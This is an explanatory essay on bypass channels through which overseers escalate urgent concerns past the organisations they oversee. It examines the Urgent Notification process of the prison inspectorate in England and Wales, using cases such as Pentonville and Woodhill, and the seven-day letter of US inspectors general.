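# Bypass channels: how regulators escalate urgent concerns past the organisations they regulate

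## What is a bypass channel, and why would a regulator need one?

A bypass channel is a formal route by which an outside overseer sends an urgent concern to a senior official without going through the organisation it oversees (the operator). The overseer may be an inspectorate, an auditor or a regulator, and the operator may be a prison service, a bank, a manufacturer or a company that develops AI. In England and Wales, for example, the Chief Inspector of Prisons can send the Justice Secretary a public letter called an Urgent Notification. In the United States, an inspector general can issue a seven-day letter, a report that the agency head must pass to Congress within a week.

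In most oversight, an inspector deals with the operator throughout. The case for a separate channel depends on what can go wrong with that arrangement.

### The ordinary route

HM Inspectorate of Prisons, which inspects prisons in England and Wales, describes the ordinary route in unusual detail in its *Inspection framework* (2025). A team arrives with at most half an hour's notice and works in the prison over two weeks. The team leader tells the governor the main findings at least once a day and invites the governor to challenge them with evidence. If inspectors find a significant concern, such as a possible breach of security, they usually take it to the relevant lead in HM Prison and Probation Service, the agency responsible for the prisons. On the final day they present their findings to the prison. The prison service then checks a draft of the report for factual accuracy. The finished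 report should appear within 14 weeks of the inspection, and the prison should have an action plan ready three months after that.

Every one of these steps passes through the operator. Prison staff know the building, can spot an inspector's mistakes and will have to carry out the repairs, so the arrangement is sensible for problems like a poor education programme or a shabby visits hall. But a minister can read the report only when it comes out, some months after the inspectors saw the problem, and then hears about repairs mostly from the prison service.

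### How it fails in an emergency

Delay is the most obvious failure. The inspectorate's framework allows roughly six months between the end of an inspection and the action plan. Practice can be quicker. HMPPS's *HMP & YOI Brinsford Action plan* (2026) records that inspectors finished at Brinsford on 30 April 2026, their report came out on 27 July, and the prison service submitted its plan three days later. But even three months is hard to reconcile with the inspectorate's lowest grade, which by definition calls for immediate remedial action. By contrast, inspectors left Pentonville prison in London on 10 July 2025, and the Chief Inspector, Charlie Taylor, wrote to the Justice Secretary six days later (*Urgent Notification*, 2025).

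Softening is harder to see from outside. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) proposed that officials distort the information they pass upwards, and that in many common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level rather than cancel out. People at the top of a tall hierarchy can end up with a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Downs offered this as a hypothesis and left out the supporting argument to fit a word limit, so the evidence has to come from cases.

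Volume 1 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) documents how warnings can weaken as they move up an organisation. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, foam had broken off the external tank on an earlier flight and struck a booster rocket. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers restated older assessments of foam loss and did not ask why the piece had come away. At the review before Columbia's last flight, nobody discussed the strike. The Board observed that information gets shorter and simpler as it moves up, and that weak signals drop out of memos and presentations on the way. This can happen without anyone lying, because people repeat a reassuring conclusion until they stop treating the issue as a problem.

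Operators also have an interest in not being seen to fail. The economist Albert Breton argued, in a chapter on the behaviour of bureaus, that officials withhold or alter information so that those above them will think well of them. Liverpool prison shows how softening and self-interest can combine. Inspectors gave it a bad report in May 2015, and the governor was responsible for both the action plan that followed and reporting progress on it. In the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Michael Spurr, then head of the prison service, recalled that by May 2017 the prison was describing 66% of the recommendations as on track. "That was not right," he said. Inspectors returned unannounced that September and found that the prison had achieved 25% of the recommendations, according to the then Chief Inspector, Peter Clarke, in HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Response by HM Chief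 Inspector of Prisons to Justice Select Committee report* (2018).

The two percentages measure slightly different things, since a recommendation can be on track before it is completed. Still, Spurr accepted that the prison had overestimated its progress, and he replaced its management team straight after the September inspection. A governor who can foresee being replaced has little reason to volunteer bad news.

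Concealment was only part of the problem at Liverpool. Spurr told the Justice Committee that the regional manager had 12 prisons to watch, with two operational managers and a secretary to help, and that governors across the service were in "coping mode". The 2015 report was public, so any minister could have read it. But Spurr knew of no formal process for telling ministers how the prison was responding to each recommendation, and no minister had asked him. A warning sent over the governor's head in 2015 would therefore have given ministers little information that was not already published. It could have helped only by requiring a particular person at the top to respond.

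Downs thought leaders could counter distortion with spare information channels and devices that skip the middle levels of a hierarchy. He considered them necessary, though they look inefficient, because leaders need a way to check the information they receive through official channels. He was thinking of the internal workings of a bureau, and a bypass channel applies the same idea to information from an outsider.

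### What a bypass channel is not

A bypass channel is different from an incident report, which an operator makes about itself. Incident reports are valuable, and the prison inspectorate uses the prison service's reports when it decides where to inspect next. But the operator chooses the words and often decides whether an event counts as an incident, so it can soften a report just as it can soften any other message it sends.

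Whistleblowing starts with an employee, who may know more than any inspector but usually acts alone, at some risk to their career, and has no right to collect further evidence. An overseer who uses a bypass channel holds an office with powers of access and a recognised standing to complain. The overseer usually does not depend on the company for a living, though the difference narrows when the overseer works inside the company or is paid by it.

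An enforcement order requires the operator to act, for example by stopping a process, closing a wing or paying a fine. A bypass channel changes only who knows about a problem and who has to answer for it. HM Inspectorate of Prisons has a bypass channel but cannot issue enforcement orders. It says on its website that it is "not a regulator and cannot close prisons". Some overseers have both powers. An overseer that can shut a plant immediately has less need of a bypass channel, but it may still want one if the fault is too widespread or too political for a single order to fix.

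Routine inspection reports come closest to a bypass channel, since they are public and ministers can read them. But they are published on the normal schedule, after the operator has checked the draft, and it is usually the operator who has to reply.

### Seven parts

Any bypass channel has seven parts, all of which appear in the following invented case. An inspector visits a chemical plant and finds that staff have disconnected the relief valve on a chlorine tank because it kept interrupting production. The manager promises to reconnect it at the next planned shutdown, five months away. Ordinarily, the inspectorate would put the finding in a draft report and send it to the company. In this case, however, the law also gives the inspectorate a bypass channel.

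| Part | What the rules have to settle | At the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Which person or office can send the concern | The chief inspector, on the site inspector's evidence |
| Trigger | The condition that permits or obliges the overseer to send it | A fault that could kill people outside the fence before the next routine inspection |
| Addressee | The official or body that receives it and should act | The industry minister |
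| Deadline | How soon the overseer must send it | Three days after the finding |
| Publicity | Who else sees it, and when | The inspectorate publishes the letter a day later, without details that would help a saboteur |
| Duty to respond | What the addressee must do, and by when | The minister states in public, within 14 days, what will happen to the tank |
| Follow-up | Who checks the result | The inspector returns within two months and publishes what the visit found |

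The right setting varies with the industry. A bank supervisor would probably want the letter to stay private, because news of the alarm could itself start a run on the bank. The minister's duty to respond and independent follow-up are harder to do without. If the minister has no duty to respond, the letter can go unanswered, much as the Liverpool report did. If nobody independent follows up, the minister has to rely on the company's word that the valve is back in place, as in the ordinary route. After Liverpool, Clarke pressed the need for independent follow-up, saying that HM Inspectorate of Prisons believed progress on inspectors' recommendations had to be independently verifiable.

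Real channels often lack several parts. Each prison in England and Wales has an independent monitoring board, whose members visit frequently and may enter any part of the prison and interview any prisoner out of officers' hearing. Under rule 77 of *The Prison Rules 1999*, the board must immediately inform the Secretary of State of any abuse it learns of. This rule specifies the user, the trigger, the addressee and the deadline. But the part of the Rules that governs the boards does not require the report to be published, the Secretary of State to reply or anyone to follow up.

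### Mandatory and discretionary triggers

An overseer must send a concern through a mandatory channel once the trigger is met, but can choose whether to use a discretionary one. The monitoring boards have one of each. *The Prison Rules 1999* require a board to report abuse at once, and also to report to the Secretary of State any matter that it considers "expedient to report".

Both paragraphs use the word "shall", so the verb doesn't reliably show which kind of channel each one creates. The difference is whether the duty to report is triggered by a fact or by the overseer's opinion. If overseers must report whatever they think worth reporting, they still have discretion, even though the rule is worded as an obligation. The Urgent Notification works similarly. In its framework, HM Inspectorate of Prisons states that the Chief Inspector "will" write to the Justice Secretary, but leaves the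 Chief Inspector to judge whether a prison warrants the letter. A factual trigger can also leave some room for judgement. Rule 77 does not define "abuse", so a board that wanted to avoid a quarrel could decide that it had seen only rough handling.

Discretion lets an experienced inspector consider things the rules don't cover and avoid sending trivial alarms to a minister. But it also exposes the inspector to pressure from the operator, who knows that the letter is a choice and so has a reason to argue against it beforehand and resent it afterwards. A mandatory trigger removes much of that pressure, since the chief inspector in the chlorine case can truthfully tell the company that the law left no alternative. However, a mandatory trigger is rigid. If it is too low, the addressee gets so many letters that none seems urgent. If sending a letter has heavy consequences, an inspector may be tempted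 to grade the fault just below the threshold.

### Control of the message

A bypass channel lets the overseer raise a concern without the operator being able to reword it, hold it back or decide how far up it travels. Most channels involve very little secrecy, and the operator generally knows that the message is coming. Under the prison procedure, as the Ministry of Justice outlines it in *The Urgent Notification process*, the inspector tells the governor verbally before the letter goes to the minister. Monitoring boards must also draw the governor's attention to anything that calls for it.

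Telling the operator makes practical sense because the plant manager can reconnect the valve that afternoon, well before a minister reads the letter, and can point out if the inspector has misread a gauge. Notice also gives the manager a few days to lobby the ministry or tidy the site. That drawback is usually acceptable, but not when the concern is that managers are falsifying records or destroying evidence. A channel meant for such cases needs a rule that lets the overseer escalate without telling the operator.

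An operator that knows of the concern still loses the chance to check the written draft. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Pentonville debrief 1* (2025), the material that inspectors presented to the prison, warns that the assessments are indicative and that the Chief Inspector may change them on reflection or on new evidence. A letter sent within a week has to rely on findings that are still provisional. The inspectorate's daily conversations with the governor partly make up for this, because they give the governor several chances to object before the letter is sent. Some risk of error remains. Waiting for an agreed text would remove it, but would also give the operator back its control over the timing.

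## How does the prison inspectorate's Urgent Notification work, and do prisons improve after it?

### A bill that fell

The Urgent Notification began as a proposal in the *Prisons and Courts Bill*, which the UK government published in February 2017. Clause 2, on the Chief Inspector of Prisons, would have required the Justice Secretary to answer an urgent notification within 28 days and the inspectorate's ordinary recommendations within 90. A committee of MPs welcomed both duties, according to The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law.

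One amendment would have cut the deadline for a reply from 28 days to 14. The minister opposed it in the committee debate (*Her Majesty's Chief Inspector and Inspectorate of Prisons*, on TheyWorkForYou), arguing that action would start on the first day and that officials should put their energy into repairs before writing a report about them. That is a fair point, since a reply written in 14 days would consist mostly of intentions, although replies written in 28 days also contained many.

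The bill never passed. Parliament dissolved on 3 May 2017 for a general election, and the Queen's Speech in June promised new legislation on the courts but not on prisons. Russell Webster, in *What's in the 2017 Prison and Courts Bill* (2017), recorded the "intense disappointment" of Peter Clarke, then Chief Inspector.

In November 2017, the Ministry of Justice agreed a protocol with Clarke's inspectorate that restored part of what was lost with the bill's prison provisions. Clarke welcomed it because the Justice Secretary had accepted that he and his successors would be publicly accountable for an urgent response, but he still regretted losing the provisions (HM Inspectorate of Prisons, *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons welcomes new urgent notification agreement*, 2017). He first used the procedure two months later, at Nottingham prison (Russell Webster, 2018).

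Urgent Notification is based on an agreement between the Ministry of Justice and the prison inspectorate. The version that Chief Inspectors now cite dates from October 2019. A Justice Secretary could presumably withdraw from the agreement without asking Parliament, and one who answered a notification late would be embarrassed but would not breach a statutory duty. The Chief Inspector's annual report is more secure because it goes to Parliament under the Prison Act 1952.

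The bill would probably have had a limited effect. It would have required ministers to reply, but a poor reply would have met that duty. Recent Justice Secretaries have in any case acted as though the deadline were legally binding.

### From the inspection to the reply

After warning the governor, the Chief Inspector must write to the Justice Secretary within seven calendar days of the inspection ending, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Urgent Notifications and IRPs*. The letter states the concerns and the reasons for them, summarises the inspectors' judgements and identifies what needs to improve. The procedure also covers young offender institutions and secure training centres, which hold children. Before writing about a secure training centre, the Chief Inspector seeks agreement from Ofsted, which inspects education and children's services, and from the Care Quality Commission,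 which regulates health care.

The inspectorate publishes the letter, and officials at the Ministry of Justice follow a timetable for responding. A senior board appoints someone to lead the response and sets the priorities. A working group drafts detailed actions until about day 21, with input from ministers. In the last week, the board signs off the plan, and ministers approve it and the reply. The ministry publishes both on day 28. The Ministry of Justice's *Urgent Notification process* (2017) also commits the ministry to a longer-term plan for sustained improvement. The officials' timetable includes an annual update on every prison that has had a notification.

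The ministry keeps a web page for each case. Four of these pages show how closely officials work to the limit: *Urgent notification for HMP Pentonville* (2025), *Second urgent notification for Oakhill Secure Training Centre* (2025), *Urgent notification for HMP Swaleside* and *Second Urgent Notification for HMP Woodhill* (2026).

| Establishment | Chief Inspector's letter | Letter made public | Minister's reply made public | Days from publication to reply |
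|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentonville | 16 July 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 15 August 2025 | 28 |
| Oakhill | 30 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 28 |
| Swaleside | 15 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 28 |
| Woodhill | 17 March 2026 | 19 March 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 28 |

The ministry evidently counts the deadline from the day the letter becomes public, a day or two after the Chief Inspector writes it, and then takes all the time allowed. The Justice Secretary dated her reply on Pentonville 7 August, but it became public eight days later. These delays did little harm. The protocol's deadline governs when the public gets an answer, and meeting it gives little indication of when anything in the prison will change.

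The prison service comes back into the process almost at once. It is an agency of the same ministry, and its managers help to write the action plan and are responsible for most of the actions in it. The Chief Inspector can bypass the prison service to raise a warning but still relies on it for the remedy, which is hard to avoid because nobody else runs the prisons.

The outside check on the work is the independent review of progress. A small team of inspectors returns eight to 12 months after the original inspection and stays for two and a half days. They choose in advance which concerns to follow up, usually no more than 15, and give each of them one of four grades:

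- **No meaningful progress:** leaders have not yet formulated, resourced or started a realistic plan.
- **Insufficient progress:** leaders have started on a realistic plan, but life for prisoners has improved too slowly or not at all.
- **Reasonable progress:** a realistic plan is under way, with evidence that it will last and some early improvement for prisoners.
- **Good progress:** leaders have carried out the plan and prisoners are clearly better off.

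These grades are more lenient than an inspection score. A prison that started in a terrible state can make reasonable progress and still be bad, and the review team gives no new scores that would show this. The prison also gets at least three months' notice of the visit, whereas the inspections that led to notifications at Pentonville and Woodhill were unannounced.

The inspectorate also carries out reviews after troubling inspections that did not lead to a notification. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons for England and Wales Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) records reviews at 17 prisons in a year when only three adult prisons received a notification. A notification adds an early public letter and a reply signed by the minister.

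### How the Chief Inspector decides

The inspectorate publishes six things that it considers before issuing a notification:

- the prison's scores in the four tests that inspectors apply (safety, respect, purposeful activity and preparation for release)
- whether it has had repeated poor assessments
- what type of prison it is and the risks that it presents
- how vulnerable the people held there are
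- whether it has failed to address earlier concerns
- how confident inspectors are that it can change and improve.

The list has no thresholds or weights. Inspectors score each test from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), and a 1 for safety alone is not enough to trigger a notification. Pentonville scored 1 for safety in 2019, when the procedure already existed, but received no notification until 2025. By then it had three scores of 1 and a longer history of failure.

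Four of the six criteria describe the prison's condition or its record. The type of prison matters because the same disorder is more dangerous in a prison that holds more dangerous people. Swaleside, in Kent, holds men serving long sentences, and inspectors gave it the lowest score in all four tests.

The last criterion requires a forecast. In *Failing prison*, Rowe's article for a security trade magazine, Taylor says that Swaleside's governor had plans for improvement but had been in post for only five months and had made little headway. Another inspector might have given her a year, but Taylor sent the letter and blamed prison service leaders for leaving such a risky prison without a permanent governor for so long. The decision seems defensible, but nobody could have reached it from the six criteria alone.

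### Pentonville, July 2025 to August 2026

Pentonville is a Victorian prison in north London that takes men straight from the courts. It held 1,207 prisoners when inspectors arrived on 30 June 2025. On 16 July Taylor gave the Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, a list of failures, several of which had little to do with the age of the building. Staff were miscalculating sentences, and in the previous six months the prison had illegally held many men beyond their release dates. Staff on one wing could not say where their prisoners were during the day. New arrivals slept in dirty cells, some without bedding or a telephone.

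Three prisoners had killed themselves there since the start of the year. Inspectors looked at the staff who were supposed to be watching the most vulnerable men constantly, and found two reading books, one asleep and one missing. In a survey, 44% of prisoners said they felt unsafe, the highest figure for any prison of this kind in Taylor's time as Chief Inspector. The prison had not addressed 80% of the concerns that inspectors raised in 2022.

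Taylor accepted that an overcrowded Victorian prison is hard to run well, but said many of the failures were "firmly within the control of" the prison service's leaders. He asked for investment and a stronger senior team around the governor.

Mahmood told Taylor she would monitor the prison closely and enclosed a plan. The Ministry of Justice's *HMP Pentonville Urgent Notification Action Plan* has 18 numbered actions, each with an owner and a target date, mostly in August or September 2025. It created a senior post to lead the response, two posts to run the residential wings and the unit that manages sentences, and another for cleanliness. Two extra staff would walk the wings each day to check on vulnerable prisoners. Clerks from other London prisons and a national unit would clear the backlog of sentence calculations. The ministry had also approved funding for refurbished showers, major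 drainage repairs and other building work, but the plan does not give the amounts.

Some items committed the ministry to very little. The prison would "be considered" by a panel that allocates extra staff. Officials would review crowding but carry out any recommendations only once demand for places in London allowed. One promise of "independent assurance" meant visits by peers, who would report to the prison and to managers above it in the same service.

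The usual process ran alongside the urgent one, so their speeds can be compared. The urgent plan came out 36 days after inspectors left. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Pentonville* (2025), with 13 key concerns, followed on 30 September. The prison service submitted its response, the Ministry of Justice's *Action Plan* (2025), on 4 November, 117 days after the inspection. The notification therefore led to a published plan about 12 weeks sooner. Mahmood also claimed in her reply that the prison was already cleaner and had made important appointments.

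Inspectors returned to HMP Pentonville on 16–18 March 2026. The table gives their judgements and Ofsted's, taken from HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an independent review of progress at HMP Pentonville* (2026).

| Concern | Progress | What the visit found |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' oversight | Good | New senior managers had better control of high-risk work, though some checks were inconsistent |
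| First days in prison | Good | Cells were in better repair, but some men waited five or six hours in reception |
| Sentences and release | Good | Staff monitored releases daily and a regional team validated the data |
| Prisoners at risk of self-harm | Reasonable | Daily checks had begun, but case records still had significant gaps |
| Relations between staff and prisoners | Reasonable | Most contact was polite, but some requests still went unanswered |
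| Time out of cell | Insufficient | About a third of men had no activity and spent over 22 hours a day locked up |
| Qualifications (Ofsted) | Reasonable | New courses existed, but few prisoners had taken them |
| Quality of education and work (Ofsted) | Reasonable | Teaching had improved more in classrooms than in workshops |
| Allocation to activities (Ofsted) | Insufficient | Waiting lists were not falling quickly enough |
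| Attendance (Ofsted) | Insufficient | Too many prisoners were absent |

Seven out of ten is a decent result after eight months. The inspectors gave the notification some of the credit, reporting that the governor and his deputy had treated it as a "catalyst for change". They also reported gains from the new posts, with the person leading the response energising the senior team and extra managers improving the handling of sentences.

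The good grades were mostly for work that a few capable managers can reorganise, such as calculating release dates or preparing cells. Progress was weaker in getting hundreds of men out of their cells and into a job or a class. During the working day, inspectors found 53% of prisoners locked up and only 15% in useful activity off the wings.

The building is partly to blame for that, and so are the prison's managers. In 2025 the prison had fewer than 600 activity places for twice as many men. But Taylor had pointed out in the letter that these were enough to give most prisoners part-time work, and that many stood empty because staff allocated them badly. Attendance is still weak even though the prison has since added places.

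A second outside body broadly agrees with the inspectors. In *Drive for improvement at HMP Pentonville constrained by overcrowding and neglect* (2026), the prison's Independent Monitoring Board reported considerable improvements in the care of new arrivals and in the tracking of release dates. It also complained that work on damaged cell windows, through which drones deliver drugs, was still unfinished ten years after the board identified them as a serious concern in 2016. By January 2026, two months before the review, David Lammy had replaced Mahmood, the Justice Secretary who had promised to monitor the prison.

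### The count so far

Chief Inspectors issued at least 21 notifications to 17 establishments between January 2018 and March 2026. Ofsted led or shared those for secure training centres.

| Year | Establishments notified | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nottingham, Exeter, Birmingham, Bedford | 4 |
| 2019 | Bristol, Feltham A | 2 |
| 2020 | Rainsbrook | 1 |
| 2021 | Chelmsford, Oakhill | 2 |
| 2022 | Exeter (second) | 1 |
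| 2023 | Cookham Wood, Woodhill, Bedford (second) | 3 |
| 2024 | Wandsworth, Rochester, Manchester, Winchester | 4 |
| 2025 | Pentonville, Oakhill (second), Swaleside | 3 |
| 2026, to March | Woodhill (second) | 1 |

Rainsbrook and Oakhill are secure training centres, while Feltham A and Cookham Wood held boys in young offender institutions. The rest are adult men's prisons.

The inspectorate issued four Urgent Notifications in the year to March 2026, or roughly one for every 11 full inspections. In that year it published reports on full inspections of 40 adult prisons and three young offender institutions, and a joint report on Oakhill. The ratio is imperfect because inspections are counted by the date of the report, which comes out months after any notification. So few notifications might mean that few prisons are in crisis or that the Chief Inspector holds back from issuing them, and the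 ratio alone doesn't show which.

The inspectorate has issued Urgent Notifications more often over time, with 13 in the first six years and eight in the next two and a quarter. Most of the early ones went to old city prisons, but other types of prison have since received them. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Annual Report 2024–25* notes that Rochester was the first prison in category C (the lower of the two security grades for closed training prisons) to receive one. Swaleside was the third prison in the long-term and high-security group to receive one, after Manchester and Woodhill, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Prison latest*.

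The evidence suggests that the rise reflects worsening prisons, though the Chief Inspector could instead have become more willing to issue notifications. Taylor has attributed the four letters of 2024–25 partly to drugs, and violence had increased in two-thirds of the men's prisons his teams inspected in 2025–26.

### Prisons that come back

Four establishments have had two notifications each: Exeter (2018 and 2022), Bedford (2018 and 2023), Oakhill (2021 and 2025) and Woodhill (2023 and 2026). That is four of the 11 establishments first notified before 2024, a high rate of relapse for a measure meant to produce lasting improvement. Prisons first notified since then are excluded because they have had little time to receive a second notification.

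Woodhill, in Milton Keynes, returned to Urgent Notification fastest. Taylor wrote to Lammy on 17 March 2026, five days after inspectors left. The prison had deteriorated despite substantial support since its first notification, and had the highest rate of serious assaults on staff in the long-term and high-security group. The Justice Gap's *'Deep concern' for HMP Woodhill as inspection finds high rates of violence* cites the full report's findings that violence between prisoners had risen by 23% since the previous inspection and assaults on staff by about 38%. The report also found that 41% of prisoners tested were positive for drugs.

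These numbers almost certainly come from the March inspection, whose full report was due around June, although the article attributes them to a new inspection after the March notification. They are therefore evidence of how the prison did in the two and a half years after the first notification, not of whether the second action plan worked.

The second plan depends heavily on recruitment. Under the Ministry of Justice's *HMP Woodhill Urgent Notification Action Plan* (2026), the prison gets priority in a national advertising campaign, and managers are to bring in experienced officers from other prisons and people who have left the service. These steps are sensible for a prison short of experienced staff, but it would probably have tried them after its first notification, and the support it received then did not last.

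Repeat notifications exaggerate the failure somewhat. The Chief Inspector picks prisons with a record of poor assessments, so the procedure is used on the hardest cases. An earlier notification also makes a second more likely, because failure to address old concerns is one of the six criteria. A prison may also improve for a year or two before it gets worse again, in which case the first letter did some good. The gap between full inspections at Woodhill was long enough for this to have happened.

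Oakhill is harder to excuse. In July 2025, four years after its first notification, inspectors found that safeguarding failures had put children at risk and were still doing so. The inspectorates have since made a monitoring visit and an assurance inspection there, which is closer scrutiny than an adult prison usually gets.

### The case for the channel

The strongest evidence for the Urgent Notification is how little the same prisons improved without it. Pentonville received an ordinary inspection report in 2022, and three years later it had dealt with a fifth of the inspectors' concerns. At Swaleside, inspectors found in 2025 that the prison had fully addressed none of their concerns from 2023. After the notification at Pentonville, inspectors found at least reasonable progress on five of their six concerns within eight months. These measures differ, because a concern can show reasonable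 progress long before it is addressed, but that difference alone can't easily explain such a large improvement.

Notifications work partly through publicity. Newspapers, charities and MPs can use the published letter to hold the minister to account, and Parliament hears of it quickly. In April 2026 the prisons minister, Lord Timpson, wrote to the chair of the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee to explain that Taylor had issued a notification for Woodhill and to set out the concerns. A notification also commits the Justice Secretary to respond within weeks, whereas no minister had to respond to Liverpool's bad report in 2015.

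The letter also brings a prison staff and money. Pentonville got its new managers within a couple of months. Governors normally need permission from senior leaders in the prison service to spend more than £500 on a single item, a limit HM Inspectorate of Prisons complained about in its annual report. A notification gets a governor those leaders' attention.

### The case against it

Much of the help a notified prison receives comes from other prisons. Some of the clerks who cleared Pentonville's backlog came from elsewhere in London, and some of Woodhill's new officers are due to transfer from other prisons. This is reasonable when one prison is in danger and its neighbours are coping, but it becomes less useful with each further notification, because priority for one prison means delay for others. The help can also be temporary, as at Pentonville, where the staff who check on vulnerable prisoners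 have one-year appointments.

A second objection is that some causes of prisons' problems are outside any governor's control. In Professional Security Magazine's *Prison review*, Andrew Neilson of the Howard League for Penal Reform, a charity, commented on the growing number of notifications and said overcrowding and longer sentences were the root of the problem. Martin Lomas, the Deputy Chief Inspector, who signed the Winchester letter, attributed very poor outcomes there to "systemic failings" and called for sustained investment, The Justice Gap reported. A plan drawn up in 28 days for a single prison is badly suited to fixing these problems, and Pentonville's plan put off action on crowding indefinitely.

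A Justice Secretary can address these causes by pressing for different sentencing laws and bidding for money to build or repair prisons, which is a good reason to send the letter to the minister rather than to the head of the prison service. But the replies deal mainly with the one prison. Mahmood's letter on Pentonville and Lammy's replies to Taylor on Swaleside and Woodhill all contain the sentence "I am pleased to provide this response within the 28-day timeframe". Replying on time is always within a minister's power and is easier than reducing the prison population.

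In 2026 Lammy took up the wider problem separately, appointing the former Home Secretary Amber Rudd to review violence, drugs, staffing, capacity and the state of prison buildings, with a report due by December. The notifications probably don't deserve much credit for this. Neilson connected them to the review, but the government presented it as the next phase of its own reforms.

According to that announcement, the Ministry of Justice's *Amber Rudd to lead review into safety and security of prisons*, 14 of the 21 inspection reports published that year recorded better scores than the previous inspection. Most of those prisons cannot have had a recent notification, because the Chief Inspector issues so few. A prison at its lowest point is also likely to recover a little whatever anyone does. Some of Pentonville's improvement would therefore probably have happened without the notification,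 though perhaps not in sentence calculation, where inspectors could point to the staff who made the difference.

In his last annual report, Taylor wrote that the service sometimes seemed "more comfortable managing a crisis" than raising standards, and he noted that only about a dozen governors were still running the prisons they had run in 2020. A notification suits such a service because it declares a crisis, brings in a team and sets a deadline. Inspectors return once within a year, but the prison may then wait two or three years for its next full inspection, and Woodhill declined during that wait.

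The review at Swaleside is due in the second half of 2026, and Woodhill's is due between November 2026 and March 2027. Both prisons struggle with drugs, drones and inexperienced staff, which are harder to fix than Pentonville's problems with release dates. When inspectors published their full report on Swaleside, the prison service had agreed to replace windows and install wire to keep out drones, but had not set a date for the work.

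## How do US inspectors general and the nuclear safety board reach past an agency head?

A US inspector general works inside the agency under inspection, unlike the Chief Inspector of Prisons, who works outside the prison service and writes to the minister above it. The inspector general must by law send the most serious warnings first to the agency head, who then passes them to Congress. This bypass channel is incomplete because it gets a warning past every official below the agency head but relies on the head to deliver it to Congress.

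### An overseer inside the agency

Congress set up the inspector general system with the Inspector General Act of 1978. A Senate committee wanted to end the conflict of interest of auditors answering to the official whose programmes they audit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Seventy federal bodies now have an inspector general, under this Act or similar laws.

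An inspector general hires staff independently, can see the agency's records and reports to Congress as well as to the agency head. The head has general supervision of the inspector general but usually cannot stop an audit, investigation or subpoena. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described some exceptions in *Inspectors General* (1999). For example, the heads of the Defense, Justice and Treasury departments could halt an inquiry to protect national security or a criminal investigation, as long as Congress received written notice.

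The agency keeps some influence over the inspector general's money and job. An inspector general's budget request goes through the agency head and the President. Either may ask for less, but the President must show Congress the original figure. The President appoints half of the 70 inspectors general with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other half. Whoever appoints an inspector general can usually also remove one. In most cases they must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason, which does not have to be misconduct.

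In the 1999 survey, 15% of inspectors general appointed by the President and 27% of those appointed by agency heads told GAO that they lacked the independence their work required. Their position has probably weakened since. President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*), and inspector general offices in Cabinet departments have shrunk by an average of 19% since the end of 2024 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*).

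In amendments passed in 2022, Congress tried to prevent inquiries from being quietly dropped when an inspector general is removed. Whoever temporarily replaces the inspector general must tell the relevant committees within 15 days what work was under way. The amendments appear in the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that publishes federal law.

### The seven-day letter

The rule began as section 5(d) of the 1978 Act and is now in section 405 of title 5 of the US Code. An inspector general who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in the agency's programmes or operations must report them to the agency head immediately. The head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the appropriate committees of Congress, and may attach comments but may not alter the report.

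The seven-day deadline therefore applies to the agency head. The inspector general must report "immediately", but only after concluding that a problem is "particularly serious or flagrant". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so using the channel is largely discretionary in practice despite the mandatory wording, much like the Urgent Notification.

The rule specifies who may send the warning, what triggers it, who receives it and how quickly. It does not require anyone to publish the letter, and the agency head can comment without promising to fix anything. Congress does not have to hold a hearing or reply. The rule does not require follow-up either, although an inspector general, unlike a prison inspector, remains at the agency and can check later.

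The weakness of the letter is that it goes through the agency head, who may be at fault. The head has up to a week to write a defence, which Congress receives with the accusation. The head can also use that time to correct the problem or point out a mistake, which is an advantage. But a head determined to protect a colleague or a policy gets up to a week's warning of what Congress is about to learn.

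An agency head would find it harder to suppress the letter altogether. The 1978 Act separately requires inspectors general to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems, through their formal reports "and otherwise". If the head does not forward the letter, the inspector general can therefore telephone a congressional committee. This safeguard depends on the inspector general being willing to quarrel with the agency head, and possibly with the President.

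Congress evidently thinks the design is sound, because in 2022 it adopted the same design for complaints against inspectors general themselves. If the chair of the committee that investigates them learns of a flagrant problem in an inspector general's office, the chair reports it to that inspector general. As in the original design, the accused office then has to pass on the report. The inspector general has seven days to send it, with comments, to the President, Congress and the agency head.

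### The record of use

Nobody appears to keep a public register of seven-day letters, so the record consists of occasional surveys.

| Period | Source of the count | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1989 | Survey by a committee of inspectors general, 1986, updated in 1989 | 10, from seven inspectors general |
| January 1990 to April 1998 | GAO survey answered by 56 inspectors general | None |
| Fiscal years 2008 to 2010 | GAO survey answered by 62 inspectors general | 1 |

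The surveys do not cover the decade before fiscal year 2008 or anything after 2010. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer explains the letter but gives no count. Even so, 11 letters in the years covered is very few for a government with dozens of inspectors general. The usual explanation, which GAO's *Inspectors General* (2011) repeats, is that agencies settle such matters before a letter is needed.

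GAO describes the only letter from 2008–2010 without naming anyone. On 6 May 2009, an inspector general sent the acting head of his agency a report disagreeing with the terms of the agency's settlement with a grantee. The acting head forwarded it to numerous committee chairs on 12 May, one day before the deadline. Members of Congress took an interest, and "the issues were resolved by the President".

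The inspector general was Gerald Walpin of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which funds volunteering programmes. The settlement involved a charity founded by Kevin Johnson, who was by then mayor of Sacramento and a supporter of President Obama. In June, about five weeks after the letter, Obama removed Walpin from office. The White House said that the President had lost confidence in Walpin and that Walpin had seemed confused at a board meeting. Walpin said he was being punished for doing his job. He challenged his removal in court and lost.

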